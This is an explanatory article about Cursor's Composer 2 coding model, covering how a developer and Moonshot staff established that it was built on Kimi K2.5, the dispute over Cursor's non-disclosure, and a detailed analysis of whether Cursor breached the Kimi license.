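# Cursor's Composer 2 coding model and its Kimi K2.5 base

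## What are Cursor, Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5?

Composer 2 is an artificial intelligence (AI) model for writing software. Anysphere, a company in San Francisco, released it on 19 March 2026 inside its code editor, Cursor. Anysphere built it by taking Kimi K2.5, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had published that January, and training it further on code and programming tasks. The launch announcement did not mention Kimi. A developer found the connection within about a day, and Anysphere then confirmed it.

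### Cursor and Anysphere

Cursor is a code editor, a program in which a developer reads and changes source code. Four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded its maker, Anysphere, in 2022. Anysphere built Cursor by adding AI features to an existing editor, Visual Studio Code. The company launched its first coding assistant in 2023 and soon won over professional developers, according to Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026). It trades under its product's name, so "Cursor" usually refers to the company as well as the editor.

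SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026) reported that Cursor claimed more than a million daily users by the time of Composer 2, and that investors had valued the company at $29.3 billion the previous November. Cursor's paid plans covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside its own. VentureBeat pointed out that this arrangement was awkward because OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to sell coding tools that competed directly with Cursor.

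SpaceX has owned the company since August 2026, when Cursor announced that the purchase was complete. The editor was renamed Grok Build in November. Documents from the time of Composer 2 all use the name Cursor.

### How a coding agent works

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Cursor's *Tokens & Pricing*, a lesson in the company's online course, gives the example of "understanding", which a model might split into "under", "stand" and "ing". The model generates one token at a time, computing which token is likely to come next, adding it to the text, and repeating the computation on the longer text. Customers pay per token, at a higher rate for output than for input.

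On its own, such a model can only produce text. It becomes a coding agent when software around it turns some of its output into actions on a real codebase. For example, *Agents*, another lesson in Cursor's course, uses the request "add a dark mode toggle to my settings page." The model's input at first contains the request but probably not the settings page's code, so the model starts by producing a tool call, a short structured message containing a tool's name and inputs. In this case the tool is a search. The editor runs it and adds the results to the model's input.

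The next output might be a call to a tool named read_file with the path of a file, an example from Cursor's *Tool Calling*. The editor opens the file and adds its contents to the input too. Now that the input includes the page's structure and styling, the model writes a plan: a variable to store the setting, some style rules, the toggle itself, and changes to the page that will show it. It makes more tool calls to edit the files, then runs the tests. If a test fails, the error message becomes part of the input for the next attempt. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. The developer gets a set of changed files, which still need checking because, as Cursor warns its customers, agents sometimes repeat an approach that has already failed or make changes nobody wanted.

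Cursor's research team describes the same loop in symbols in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The agent starts from a prompt x and takes a series of actions a₁, a₂ and so on. Each action makes one or more tool calls, which return responses y₁, y₂ and so on. The model samples each action from a probability distribution

π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁),

where the vertical bar means "given". In other words, the next action depends on the original request and on everything the agent has done and received since. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the final state of the code, is a rollout.

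Everything to the right of that bar has to fit into the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. The user's request is a small part of this text. Composer 2's prompt also includes a system message with standing instructions, a specification of the tool-call format, information about recent files and the user's earlier messages. Each tool definition typically takes a few hundred tokens, and every file the agent opens adds more, so a long job can fill the window before it is finished. Cursor's *Context* explains that many AI tools respond by compressing the conversation so far. Cursor went further and trained its models to write the summaries themselves, a technique it calls self-summarization.

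Engineers call the software around a model a harness. It supplies the instructions and tools, runs the tool calls and provides the environment that holds the code. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Agent* (2026), a copy of Cursor's documentation, the company adjusts the instructions and tools for each leading model it offers. With its own model, Cursor can also adjust the model to the harness. It trained Composer 2 with equivalent tools and in the same harness that its customers use, so that training would match conditions after release as closely as possible.

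### Two kinds of training, and two earlier Composers

A model's behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of existing text and changes the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Although nobody marks the text as right or wrong, a model that gets good at predicting code learns a great deal about programming languages and how people use them.

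In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries a problem, usually several times, and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward. The developer then changes the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For Composer 2, the reward depended on whether the code was correct, concise and consistent with good engineering practice.

For the dark mode request, pretraining on code can give a model a fair idea of what a toggle looks like in a web page. RL can strengthen habits such as searching for the right file before editing anything and running the tests afterwards. Cursor reported in *Composer*, its announcement of the first model in the series, that the model learned during RL to perform complex searches and to write and run unit tests, without anyone specifically training it to do so.

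Pretraining a large model is expensive, but a developer can skip most of it by starting from a base model that someone has already trained. The developer can then continue pretraining on new data, run RL, or do both in that order.

Composer 1 came out on 29 October 2025 with version 2.0 of the Cursor editor (Willison, 2025, *Composer*). Cursor described it as a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and said it had used RL to specialize the model for software engineering. Its main attraction was speed. Cursor said it generated text four times as fast as similar models, but conceded that the best models of the day, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, outperformed it.

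Cursor announced Composer 1.5 on 9 February 2026, in a post reproduced in TestingCatalog's *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks* (2026). It had kept the same pretrained model and scaled up the RL 20-fold. Cursor wrote in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that this later training had used more computation than the base model's pretraining. The new version also generated "thinking" tokens to work through a problem before acting, and it could summarize its own progress when it ran out of context. Cursor did not name the pretrained model or the company that made it in either launch post. It again named neither when it launched Composer 2, which had a new base.

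### Moonshot AI and Kimi K2.5

Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in March 2023. Its chatbot and its family of language models are both called Kimi. Moonshot releases the language models as open-weight models, so others can download the trained parameters (weights), run them under a license, and train them further. This allowed Cursor to use a Kimi model as the base for Composer 2.

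Kimi K2.5 appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 26 January 2026, according to NVIDIA, which offers the model on its own platform and lists its license as "Modified MIT". The standard MIT license is very permissive, and Moonshot's modification requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. Moonshot calls K2.5 "open-source", though "open-weight" is a more precise term for a release of trained parameters.

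Moonshot's Kimi Team published the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) on 2 February. The team built K2.5 from an earlier model, Kimi K2, which Moonshot had pretrained on 15 trillion tokens of text. They continued training it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and visual material, so K2.5 can also process images and video. Most of this training used sequences of 4,096 tokens. A later stage lengthened the sequences in steps to 262,144 tokens, which prepares a model to work with long documents or large amounts of code.

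The team then applied its own RL on both visual and text tasks. It also trained K2.5 to split a job among several sub-agents that work in parallel. This feature, called Agent Swarm, cut waiting times by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a single agent. Moonshot released K2.5 as a finished product after all of this training. It is a "base model" only in the sense that Cursor used it as a starting point.

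K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them, about 3 percent, for any one token, because it has a mixture-of-experts design. According to NVIDIA's description, the model has 61 layers, all but one of which contain small networks called experts. In each of those layers, a routing mechanism scores 384 experts for the token and sends it through the 8 with the highest scores, or one in 48. The active share of the whole model is somewhat higher because other parts, such as the attention mechanism that relates tokens to one another, process every token.

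With this design, computation per token is closer to that of a 32-billion-parameter model, which helps make a large model fast and cheap to run. The hardware still has to hold the full trillion parameters in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts.

K2.5 is no longer Moonshot's largest model, because the company released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. But K2.5 was less than two months old in March.

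### The announcement of 19 March 2026

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* described the model's coding ability as "frontier-level", meaning comparable to that of the strongest models available. Cursor reported higher scores than Composer 1.5 on all three benchmarks it listed, and set a much lower price. It offered a standard version and a faster one, Composer 2 Fast, which cost more per token but had what Cursor called the same intelligence. Cursor made the fast version the default.

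The documentation listed a context window of 200,000 tokens, somewhat shorter than the longest sequences Moonshot used in training. It also listed the tools the model could use, including code search, file editing, shell commands and web browser control. Composer 2 was available in Cursor and in an early test version of the company's new interface. VentureBeat found no sign in the launch materials of a separate release through other platforms or a general-purpose API. Cursor did not offer the weights for download either, so outsiders could not directly compare them with another model's.

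Cursor described the training only briefly. It credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run", which provided "a far stronger base" for RL. It said it had then trained the model on long coding tasks, and that Composer 2 could now solve problems that took hundreds of actions. This account was accurate but incomplete. A specialist would have noticed that "continued" pretraining requires an existing model, but Cursor did not say whose model it was. Readers who remembered the Composer 1.5 post might reasonably have supposed that Cursor was still using the same one.

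Others believed Cursor had built the model from scratch, or at least wrote as if it had. In *How Good is Cursor's Composer 2?*, published on launch day, the newsletter writer offthegridxp remarked on how hard it was for a team of about 400 people to make capable in-house models. SiliconANGLE covered the release that evening without mentioning Kimi. Cursor encouraged this reading by calling Composer 2 "Cursor's own agentic model" in its documentation.

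Moonshot confirmed on 20 March that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, in a statement that Willison (2026) preserved. Cursor later named the base model in its technical report, and Rush thanked the Kimi team on Cursor's behalf in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor's launch post was updated with a line about the technical report but still does not mention Kimi.

Cursor left out the name Kimi K2.5, which mattered because customers could not otherwise tell what they were buying. A Chinese company had pretrained the model on roughly 30 trillion tokens before Cursor began its own training, which bears on how much credit Cursor deserved and whether some businesses would want to use the model. The omission also raised a legal question, because Kimi K2.5's license required very large commercial users to display the name.

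## How did it come out that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5?

A developer who posts on X as Fynn found the name of the base model on launch day, by intercepting a request that Cursor sent to Composer 2. Staff at Moonshot AI then compared the way the two models divide text into tokens and found a match. Within about a day of Fynn's discovery, both companies had confirmed the connection.

Cursor had avoided the question before. When Composer 1 came out in October 2025, Willison noticed that Cursor had not said whether it trained the model from scratch or started from an open-weight model such as Qwen or GLM, both Chinese. When someone on Hacker News asked Sasha Rush of Cursor whether Composer was a fine-tune of an open model, Rush replied that the team's "primary focus is on RL post-training", which left the matter open. Rush did deny a rumor that an earlier preview model called Cheetah came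 from xAI's Grok, calling it "straight up untrue". An article from the same period, KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases*, treated it as established that both editors relied on Chinese models, but Cursor still did not name a base.

### The find on launch day

Cursor has a setting called the OpenAI base URL. It holds the web address to which the editor sends requests written in OpenAI's format, and customers can change it in order to use another service that accepts the same format. Fynn set up a proxy on a local machine, a small server that records traffic passing through it, and routed Cursor's requests there. Each request in this format includes a field with the name of the model that the receiving server should run. For Composer 2, the field contained:

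`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Fynn posted the identifier on X, concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", and added, "At least rename the model ID." The post drew 2.6 million views, according to VentureBeat. Fynn also reported that Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of interception and guessed that the failure to block it in Composer 2 was an oversight. Cursor quickly blocked it.

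Accounts date the discovery differently. cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* puts it on 20 March, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) was published on launch day without mentioning Kimi and updated on 21 March to include it. The time of Fynn's post can be worked out from its number, because X builds the time of creation into each post's number. A customer linked to the post in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's own forum, and the number in that link corresponds to 18:59 UTC on 19 March. That was 11:59 in San Francisco and 2:59 on 20 March in Beijing, which may explain some of the confusion. If Cursor dated its launch post by San Francisco time, Fynn posted less than twelve hours after the launch.

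### Reading the identifier

Some parts of the identifier are easy to read and others invite guesswork.

| Part | Likely meaning | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| `accounts/anysphere/models/` | A model in Anysphere's account with a hosting company | Clear |
| `kimi-k2p5` | Kimi K2.5, with "p" for the decimal point | Clear |
| `rl` | Reinforcement learning | Nearly certain, since Cursor had announced that it used RL |
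| `0317` | 17 March, two days before the release | A guess |
| `s515` | Step 515 of a training run | A guess |
| `fast` | Composer 2 Fast, the default version | Probable |

The path at the beginning has the form that Fireworks AI uses for its customers' models. Fireworks is an inference provider, which means it runs models for others on its own hardware. It also writes "k2p5" in the web address of its article about Kimi K2.5. A reader who knew the platform could have guessed that Fireworks was involved before Moonshot announced it.

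*The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2*, an analysis from 20 March 2026, says only that the two numbers resemble a date and a training step. Even if that reading is right, 17 March could be the day Cursor started the run, saved this version or uploaded it. A count of 515 steps would not show how much training was done either, because a single step can cover a handful of rollouts or many thousands.

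The name "Kimi K2.5" was much better evidence because Cursor had no obvious reason to put another company's name on an unrelated model. Internal labels can still be out of date. Screenshots are easy to fake, but any customer could have repeated the test until Cursor blocked it.

The identifier didn't support Fynn's word "just". Cursor had announced that it continued the model's pretraining before starting RL, and the identifier doesn't refer to that stage. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* criticizes the shorthand "Kimi K2.5 plus RL" for leaving out continued pretraining, the main change Cursor had announced since Composer 1.5. The identifier was strong evidence that Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, but it didn't show how much Cursor had changed the model.

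### The tokenizer comparison

Later on 19 March, Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, wrote that the team had tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it fully consistent with Kimi's, according to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site. Based on this and the identifier, Du considered it almost certain that Composer 2 came from further training of Moonshot's model. Du was already citing the identifier, so The Decoder reversed the order when it later wrote that the connection came out only after Kimi employees had examined the model.

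A tokenizer divides text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Kimi K2.5's vocabulary has about 160,000 entries. To build a vocabulary, a developer runs a program over a large sample of text and gives entries to character sequences that recur often. The entries depend on the sample and the settings, so one tokenizer might keep "understanding" whole while another divides it into three pieces. Two companies working separately are very unlikely to produce the same vocabulary.

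A developer who trains an existing model further normally keeps its tokenizer. During pretraining, the model learns separate parameters for each numbered entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary, and the parameters for entry 5,000 are useful only while that number stands for the same piece of text. If the developer changed the vocabulary, the model would have to relearn much of this. So if two models share an unusual tokenizer, the most likely explanation is that they share a base.

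An outsider can test whether a model uses a known tokenizer without having the weights, provided the service reports token counts. The tester sends rare words, code fragments or phrases in several languages, and compares the reported counts with those from the known tokenizer. A few similar totals would mean little. Cursor said in a footnote to its launch post that Composer's tokens were similar in size to those of GPT models, and nobody took this as evidence that OpenAI had supplied the base. Exact agreement on many unusual strings is much harder to explain by chance.

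Even a perfect tokenizer match is weaker evidence than the identifier, which contained the exact version and the name of Cursor's parent company. Moonshot publishes its tokenizer along with its weights, so another company could copy it and pretrain a new model from scratch. It would also be hard to distinguish K2.5 from its predecessor, Kimi K2, with this test. But the match was independent evidence, because it did not rely on Fynn's screenshot or on what Cursor called its model.

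### Deleted posts and official statements

Du also used the post to ask Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, why Cursor had neither respected Moonshot's license nor paid any fees. Two other Moonshot employees wrote that Cursor was not authorized to use the model this way. All three then deleted their posts, so their wording survives only in screenshots and reports like KOCPC's, which is a translation.

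The deletions started rumors that Cursor had rushed to pay for a license after the posts spread. A blogger, deepakness, offered a kinder explanation in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, in which Cursor had already licensed the model through Fireworks, the Moonshot employees did not know, and they deleted their posts after Cursor explained the arrangement privately. This is plausible, since researchers often do not know what their company's sales partners have agreed. But it is a reconstruction, and the companies' statements did not include the date of the agreement, which would show which version is right.

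On 20 March, Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor on the launch and wrote, "We are proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation." In the post, which Willison (2026) reproduced in full, Moonshot described Cursor's continued pretraining and RL as an example of the open-model ecosystem it wanted to support. Moonshot added that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' platform for RL and inference "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

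This was the first official confirmation from Moonshot, which had made the base model, and it contradicted what Moonshot employees had written. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* points out that Moonshot had edited the post and that readers could not see the original version. It also treats "authorized commercial partnership" as public-relations language, since the legal terms were not disclosed. The post considerably weakened the charge of unauthorized use, but it did not settle whether the license required Cursor to give Kimi K2.5 a credit that users could see.

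Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, responded within hours, according to VentureBeat. deepakness recalls that Robinson's main post did not at first name Kimi K2.5, and that he named it after further criticism, quoting Moonshot's note. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Robinson also said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total computation.

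Aman Sanger, another founder, wrote, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog," and promised that Cursor would do better on disclosure with its next model. The Decoder reported both responses in its 21 March update.

Days later, Cursor published its technical report, which named Kimi K2.5 as the base. Five months earlier, Rush had avoided the question of what Composer 1 was built on, but he now described the training as starting from "an open base model, Kimi K2.5". The accompanying post also thanked Fireworks for its collaboration.

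### Should Cursor have named the base model?

The objection was to Cursor deliberately hiding the base model; almost nobody objected to its use of an open-weight model. In an online discussion of Fynn's find, Willison had no problem with the fine-tuning and credited Cursor's researchers with great results, but he called deliberately hiding the base disrespectful of the researchers who had created it. On his own site, he posted Moonshot's statement without comment.

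Customers raised a separate complaint in the forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*. One subscriber had believed that Cursor was building a new model itself and said they would not renew several of its most expensive plans, partly because of Kimi and partly because Cursor had just wiped their chat history. Another had come to the forum to congratulate the team and felt let down. A third was reasonably impressed by Composer 2 and had no technical concerns about Kimi, but wondered which of the company's other announcements were less than honest.

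Other customers saw nothing wrong. One thought it "pretty cool" that Cursor had trained Kimi further, and pointed out that users got a model suited to Cursor's tasks at a competitive price. Another had assumed that Cursor was adding training to existing models, and thought it might be unreasonable to expect anything else. This person suggested that Cursor sell such models under names like "GPT-120B-OSS+Cursor", which would have resolved the question of credit without harming the product.

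Cursor's silence could also be defended as ordinary business practice, since shops sell outside manufacturers' goods under their own brands. Customers can judge a coding model's quality by the code it writes, but some companies also have to check where their software comes from, and testing won't reveal who trained a model or on what terms the seller uses it. eWEEK and VentureBeat both raised this problem for business customers. The store-brand comparison also assumes that the manufacturer has agreed to stay anonymous. Moonshot's license required its largest commercial users to credit the model, and its employees' first reaction did not suggest that the company had agreed to anonymity.

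Cognition, the company behind Windsurf, was also vague about the base of its own coding model, SWE-1.5. It wrote that it had selected "a strong open-source model" but didn't name it, and users suspected GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Cognition's customers at least knew that another developer had done the pretraining, whereas the only hint of this in Cursor's launch post was the word "continued".

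The omission was probably not just the oversight that "a miss" suggests, because Cursor had launched three Composer models without naming a base, and Rush had avoided a direct question about the first. But a company determined to keep the base secret would probably have changed the identifier, and blocking interception in Composer 1.5 could have been routine security. Most likely, Cursor preferred not to discuss its base models but made no great effort to conceal this one.

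Sanger's apology did not explain why Cursor had not disclosed the Kimi base, but commentators suggested motives. VentureBeat pointed to Cursor's high valuation, which depended on investors seeing it as an AI research company, and to the political awkwardness of using a Chinese model. The Decoder thought Cursor did not want to admit that, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it could not build a frontier model alone. It also thought that not disclosing the base was a commercial mistake, because Cursor could have presented Composer 2 as proof that a small team with a good open model could compete with laboratories spending billions.

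Sanger's promise matched what most of Cursor's critics wanted, but it applied only to future models. Willison was still annoyed that Cursor had not identified the base of Composer 1.

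## Did Cursor break the Kimi K2.5 license?

Cursor probably did not break the license, if Moonshot's official account is right. The public license for Kimi K2.5 requires a company of Cursor's size to show the model's name in its product, and Cursor did not. But Moonshot could offer the model to particular companies on other terms, and it stated that Cursor had used K2.5 through Fireworks AI as part of an authorized partnership. None of the three companies has published the partnership's terms, so outsiders can't check whether those terms waived the display requirement or were already in force when Composer 2 came out.

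### What the license requires

Moonshot wrote the license for an earlier model, Kimi K2, and reused it. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) begins with the standard MIT text. Anyone who obtains a copy may use, modify, sublicense and sell the software free of charge, provided they keep the copyright and permission notices in any copies. A disclaimer of warranties follows. Moonshot then added one sentence of its own, which applies when somebody uses "the Software (or any derivative works thereof)" for a commercial product or service that has either

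- more than 100 million monthly active users, or
- more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

The company behind that product must "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2" on its user interface. Moonshot changed only the name in the K2.5 version of this sentence, according to the copy that Hacker News user Tepix posted in a January 2026 discussion of the model's release.

Some of the accusations made against Cursor in March don't match the license. deepakness recalled critics claiming that Moonshot's terms prohibited commercial use, but the license expressly allows people to sell the software. Yulun Du of Moonshot complained that Cursor had paid no fees, but the public license doesn't require any. Companies above the threshold only have to display the name "Kimi K2.5" on screen.

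The added sentence mattered for a company like Cursor because it covers use as well as distribution. Under the ordinary MIT license, a company that modifies software and runs it on servers without distributing copies has almost no obligations. Cursor did not release Composer 2's weights, so the usual duty to pass on the copyright notice hardly affected it. But Moonshot's display requirement applies even if no customer receives a copy of the model.

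### The case for a breach

The argument that Cursor broke the license needs four premises:

1. Cursor used Kimi K2.5, or a derivative work of it, for a commercial product.
2. That product passed one of the two thresholds.
3. Its user interface did not prominently display "Kimi K2.5".
4. The public license governed Cursor's use of the model.

Composer 2 is plainly a derivative of K2.5 in the everyday sense, but it is less certain that it is one in the legal sense. In copyright law, a derivative work is one based on an earlier protected work, as a translation is based on a novel. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, because an automated procedure produces them, not a person. Moonshot's license also defines "Software" as software and its documentation, without mentioning weights. Still, it would be odd to read the license as excluding the weights, since they were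 the main thing Moonshot was releasing.

Moonshot would not have to win that argument, because its sentence also applies when the original software is "used for" a product. This wording had puzzled specialists long before Composer 2. In July 2025, Maffulli (2025) asked a mailing list of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, about Moonshot's addition. The message was titled *A new kind of badgeware license?* ("Badgeware" is software whose license obliges users to display the original developer's name or logo.) Fontana (2025), a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, replied that "used for" was "inherently confusing" and probably not idiomatic English. Duan (2025) asked whether it would cover someone who only used Kimi to clean a dataset and then trained a separate model on the result.

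That would be a hard case. Composer 2 is an easier one, because Cursor's customers were running a model that had begun as K2.5.

Cursor did not come close to the user threshold. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) gives it more than 1 million daily active users. Recording Law's *What Model Is Cursor's Composer 2.0?* (2026), an unsigned article that makes the fullest legal case against Cursor, infers from a similar figure that Cursor almost certainly had over 100 million monthly users. This can't be right, because even if a different million people had opened Cursor every day, the monthly total would be about 30 million.

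The revenue threshold is a different matter, and passing either one is enough. Bloomberg reported in early March, citing an insider, that Cursor's annual revenue had passed $2 billion in February, according to Techzine's *Annual revenue of AI coding assistant Cursor reaches $2 billion*. The monthly figure follows:

$2,000 million ÷ 12 ≈ $167 million

$167 million ÷ $20 million ≈ 8.3

So Cursor was taking in roughly eight times the limit. The $2 billion was a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, not an audited annual total. Dividing it by twelve approximates recent monthly revenue, which is what matters for a monthly test. Cursor itself had announced in November 2025 that it had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, Silicon Canals reported. That was already about $83 million a month, four times the limit.

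The editor is the more natural candidate for a "product or service" with a user interface, because people subscribed to Cursor and used Composer 2 through Cursor's interface. But Cursor could have argued that the relevant product was Composer 2 alone. Its customers also paid for other companies' models, and Cursor has not published Composer 2's share of revenue. Based on the February figures, Composer 2 would have needed about 12 percent of total revenue to pass $20 million a month.

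According to Recording Law, the name "Kimi K2.5" appeared nowhere in Cursor's interface as of 20 March. Fontana had wondered whether a line such as "We used Kimi K2 for this product" would satisfy Moonshot, or whether a company had to put "Kimi K2" on the product as though it were its own brand. Cursor had done neither, and its later acknowledgments on X and in the technical report were not part of the user interface.

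The public license may not have governed Cursor's use at all. It grants permission to "any person obtaining a copy", and its display duty applies to "your" products. If Cursor downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and had no other agreement, it was the licensee and had the display duty. If Fireworks obtained the copy and Cursor worked with it only on Fireworks' platform, Cursor could argue that Fireworks was the licensee and Cursor only a customer.

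Being a Fireworks customer would not by itself have excused Cursor from displaying the Kimi K2.5 name. Moonshot's license allows sublicensing, but a company normally can't pass on broader rights than it holds. If Fireworks had K2.5 only under the public license, it could not excuse its largest customers from the display requirement. Duan pointed out that the license does not explain how to count monthly users when one company sublicenses the model to another.

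Moonshot's statement also left it partly unclear how Cursor got the model. On access, it mentioned only RL and inference on Fireworks' platform. Moonshot praised Cursor's continued pretraining in the same post but did not say where Cursor did it, so Cursor may have had its own copy of the weights for that work.

The first three premises are strong, then, despite the loose drafting. If Cursor had only the public license, it very probably broke it.

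### What a breach could have led to

Recording Law argues that Cursor could have lost its permission to use the model by not displaying the name, which would make its use copyright infringement. The main precedent is *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 case about model-railroad software in which the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the owner of open-source software can enforce the conditions of its license under copyright law, not only contract law.

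The distinction affects what a court can order. The usual remedy for breach of contract is compensation for the loss, and Moonshot's loss from the absence of "Kimi K2.5" in a menu would be hard to quantify. A copyright owner can also seek the infringer's profits, or statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful. Cursor's reported revenue was about $150,000 every 40 minutes. An injunction would have been far more serious, since a court could have ordered Cursor to stop running Composer 2 until it complied.

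*Jacobsen* helps Moonshot only if the display requirement is a condition of the permission rather than a separate promise. The standard MIT text grants its rights "subject to the following conditions" and then requires users to keep the notices. Moonshot put its own sentence at the end, after the warranty disclaimer, and wrote that the user "shall" display the name. Cursor could have argued that the sentence was therefore not one of the conditions. Moonshot could have answered that it had called the sentence a modification of the license, which made the sentence part of the terms of the permission. Moonshot's reading seems better, but placing the sentence a few lines higher would have avoided the argument.

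No court has ruled on the license's naming requirement, and no regulator has found that Cursor violated it. A complaint would most likely have led to a letter asking Cursor to add the name "Kimi K2.5", which it could have done with a small change to its model menu.

### The terms with Fireworks

Lee Robinson said Cursor complied through its "inference partner terms", Recording Law reported. Moonshot's official account then described the use as part of "an authorized commercial partnership", in the post that Willison reproduced. Cursor did not dispute the revenue figures or claim that Composer 2 was too different from K2.5 to fall under the license.

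This is a good defense if the terms waived the display requirement. A public license is an offer to everybody, and the owner can still make a different agreement with one company. Software firms often release a program under a public license and sell other terms to customers who dislike its conditions. Those customers get permission from their own agreement and do not need the public license. Moonshot could have let Fireworks offer K2.5 to business customers without any display requirement, perhaps in return for a share of the revenue. Cursor would then not have had to display the label, however large the company was.

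NVIDIA, for example, offers *Kimi K2.5* under several sets of terms. Its page for the model puts the trial service under NVIDIA's terms of service and the model under NVIDIA's Open Model License Agreement, and lists the Modified MIT License as additional information. A customer would have to read all three to find out whether the display requirement still applied. Cursor's agreement with Fireworks could also involve several sets of terms.

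Recording Law's article objects that compliance by the hosting company might not satisfy a requirement about the user interface. Robinson's phrase could mean either that Fireworks had followed the public license on Cursor's behalf or that Moonshot had agreed to different terms. In the first case the objection is serious, because Fireworks could hardly display anything inside Cursor's editor. In the second, the wording of the public license no longer matters.

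Moonshot's phrase also doesn't show that Cursor could leave the model's name off, because permission to use a model commercially doesn't by itself include that. VentureBeat wrote that "the use was commercially licensed" and, in the same article, that Cursor may not at first have met the attribution requirement. Both can be true, since Moonshot might have approved Fireworks to host K2.5 for large companies while still requiring the name to be displayed.

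The date of the agreement is also unknown. If Fireworks' arrangement with Moonshot predated 19 March and waived the display requirement, Cursor never broke the license. If the companies settled the terms only after Fynn's post, Cursor may have been in breach for about a day before Moonshot forgave it. The employees' deleted accusations fit either date, but the earlier one seems more likely because Cursor was already running Composer 2 on Fireworks' platform at launch, and a hosting company with a customer this large had good reason to get Moonshot's approval beforehand.

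Moonshot could have had commercial reasons to be generous, since a public quarrel would have put off other American customers and Composer 2 was good advertising for K2.5. But Moonshot was also the party the license protected. Its official post did not ask for a label, and a company that has publicly called a use "authorized" would struggle to persuade a court later that the same use was infringement. Cursor's other critics could not sue in Moonshot's place, because generally only the owner can enforce a copyright. After 20 March, Cursor faced little legal risk over Composer 2, although the public still could not see why.

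### Llama's license and Moonshot's later terms

Meta required a credit before Moonshot did. When Kimi K2 came out, a Hacker News user described its license as a mixture of two terms that Meta had used for its Llama models: a requirement to display "Built with Llama", and special treatment of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Meta applies these terms separately. Any company that offers a product containing Llama must display the credit, and those with more than 700 million monthly users must also ask Meta for their own license.

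Meta's credit requirement is easier to meet, because a company can put the credit on a website, in a blog post, in the product's documentation or in the interface. One line in Cursor's launch post would have met it. But Meta is stricter about names. Since Llama 3, anyone who fine-tunes a Llama model and offers the result to others has had to start the new model's name with "Llama". Under those terms, Cursor could not have called a model built on Llama simply "Composer 2".

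Open-source specialists disliked Moonshot's requirement for reasons unrelated to Cursor. Fleming (2025) thought it broke the Open Source Definition because it relied on every product having a user interface, and Fontana also suspected that it did not conform. Berkus (2025) considered it unwise for a company that wanted to keep control of its trademark. Composer 2 illustrates Berkus's concern, because the requirement would have put the name "Kimi K2.5" on a model whose behavior Cursor had changed through its own training.

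Moonshot rewrote its terms when it released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the license is no longer labeled "modified MIT". Moonshot itself describes K3 as "open weight", whereas it called K2.5 "open-source". The display requirement keeps the same two thresholds, but the name to display is now "Kimi K3". Moonshot also made three drafting changes that would have made the case against Cursor simpler. The definition of "Software" now includes model weights and parameters, fine-tuning appears among the permitted uses, and the display requirement is a numbered item in the list of conditions.

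The K3 license also exempts "certified inference partners", and customers who use K3 through them, from the display requirement and the new rules for hosting companies. K2.5's license had no such exemption. The exemption closely matches what Robinson claimed for Cursor four months earlier. Moonshot may have written down how it already treated such partners, which would support Cursor's account, or it may have noticed during the Composer 2 dispute that its public license lacked the exemption. Either way, a company that now uses K3 as Cursor used K2.5 can point to a published rule if its host is certified.

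The K3 license is stricter for hosting companies. Any business that sells access to language models, and whose group has more than $20 million in total revenue over twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. That threshold is a twelfth of the revenue threshold for the display requirement. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* called it "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Willison still counted seven providers offering K3 on the OpenRouter marketplace when the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's prices.

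This rule would not normally cover an editor like Cursor, because Moonshot excludes products that offer a model only inside particular features or a harness. But a licensee's affiliates also count, and SpaceX now owns both Cursor and xAI, which sells developers access to its Grok models. Cursor would therefore probably need its own agreement with Moonshot or a certified partner to build a commercial product on K3 today.

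## Why did Cursor choose Kimi K2.5, and how did it train the model further?

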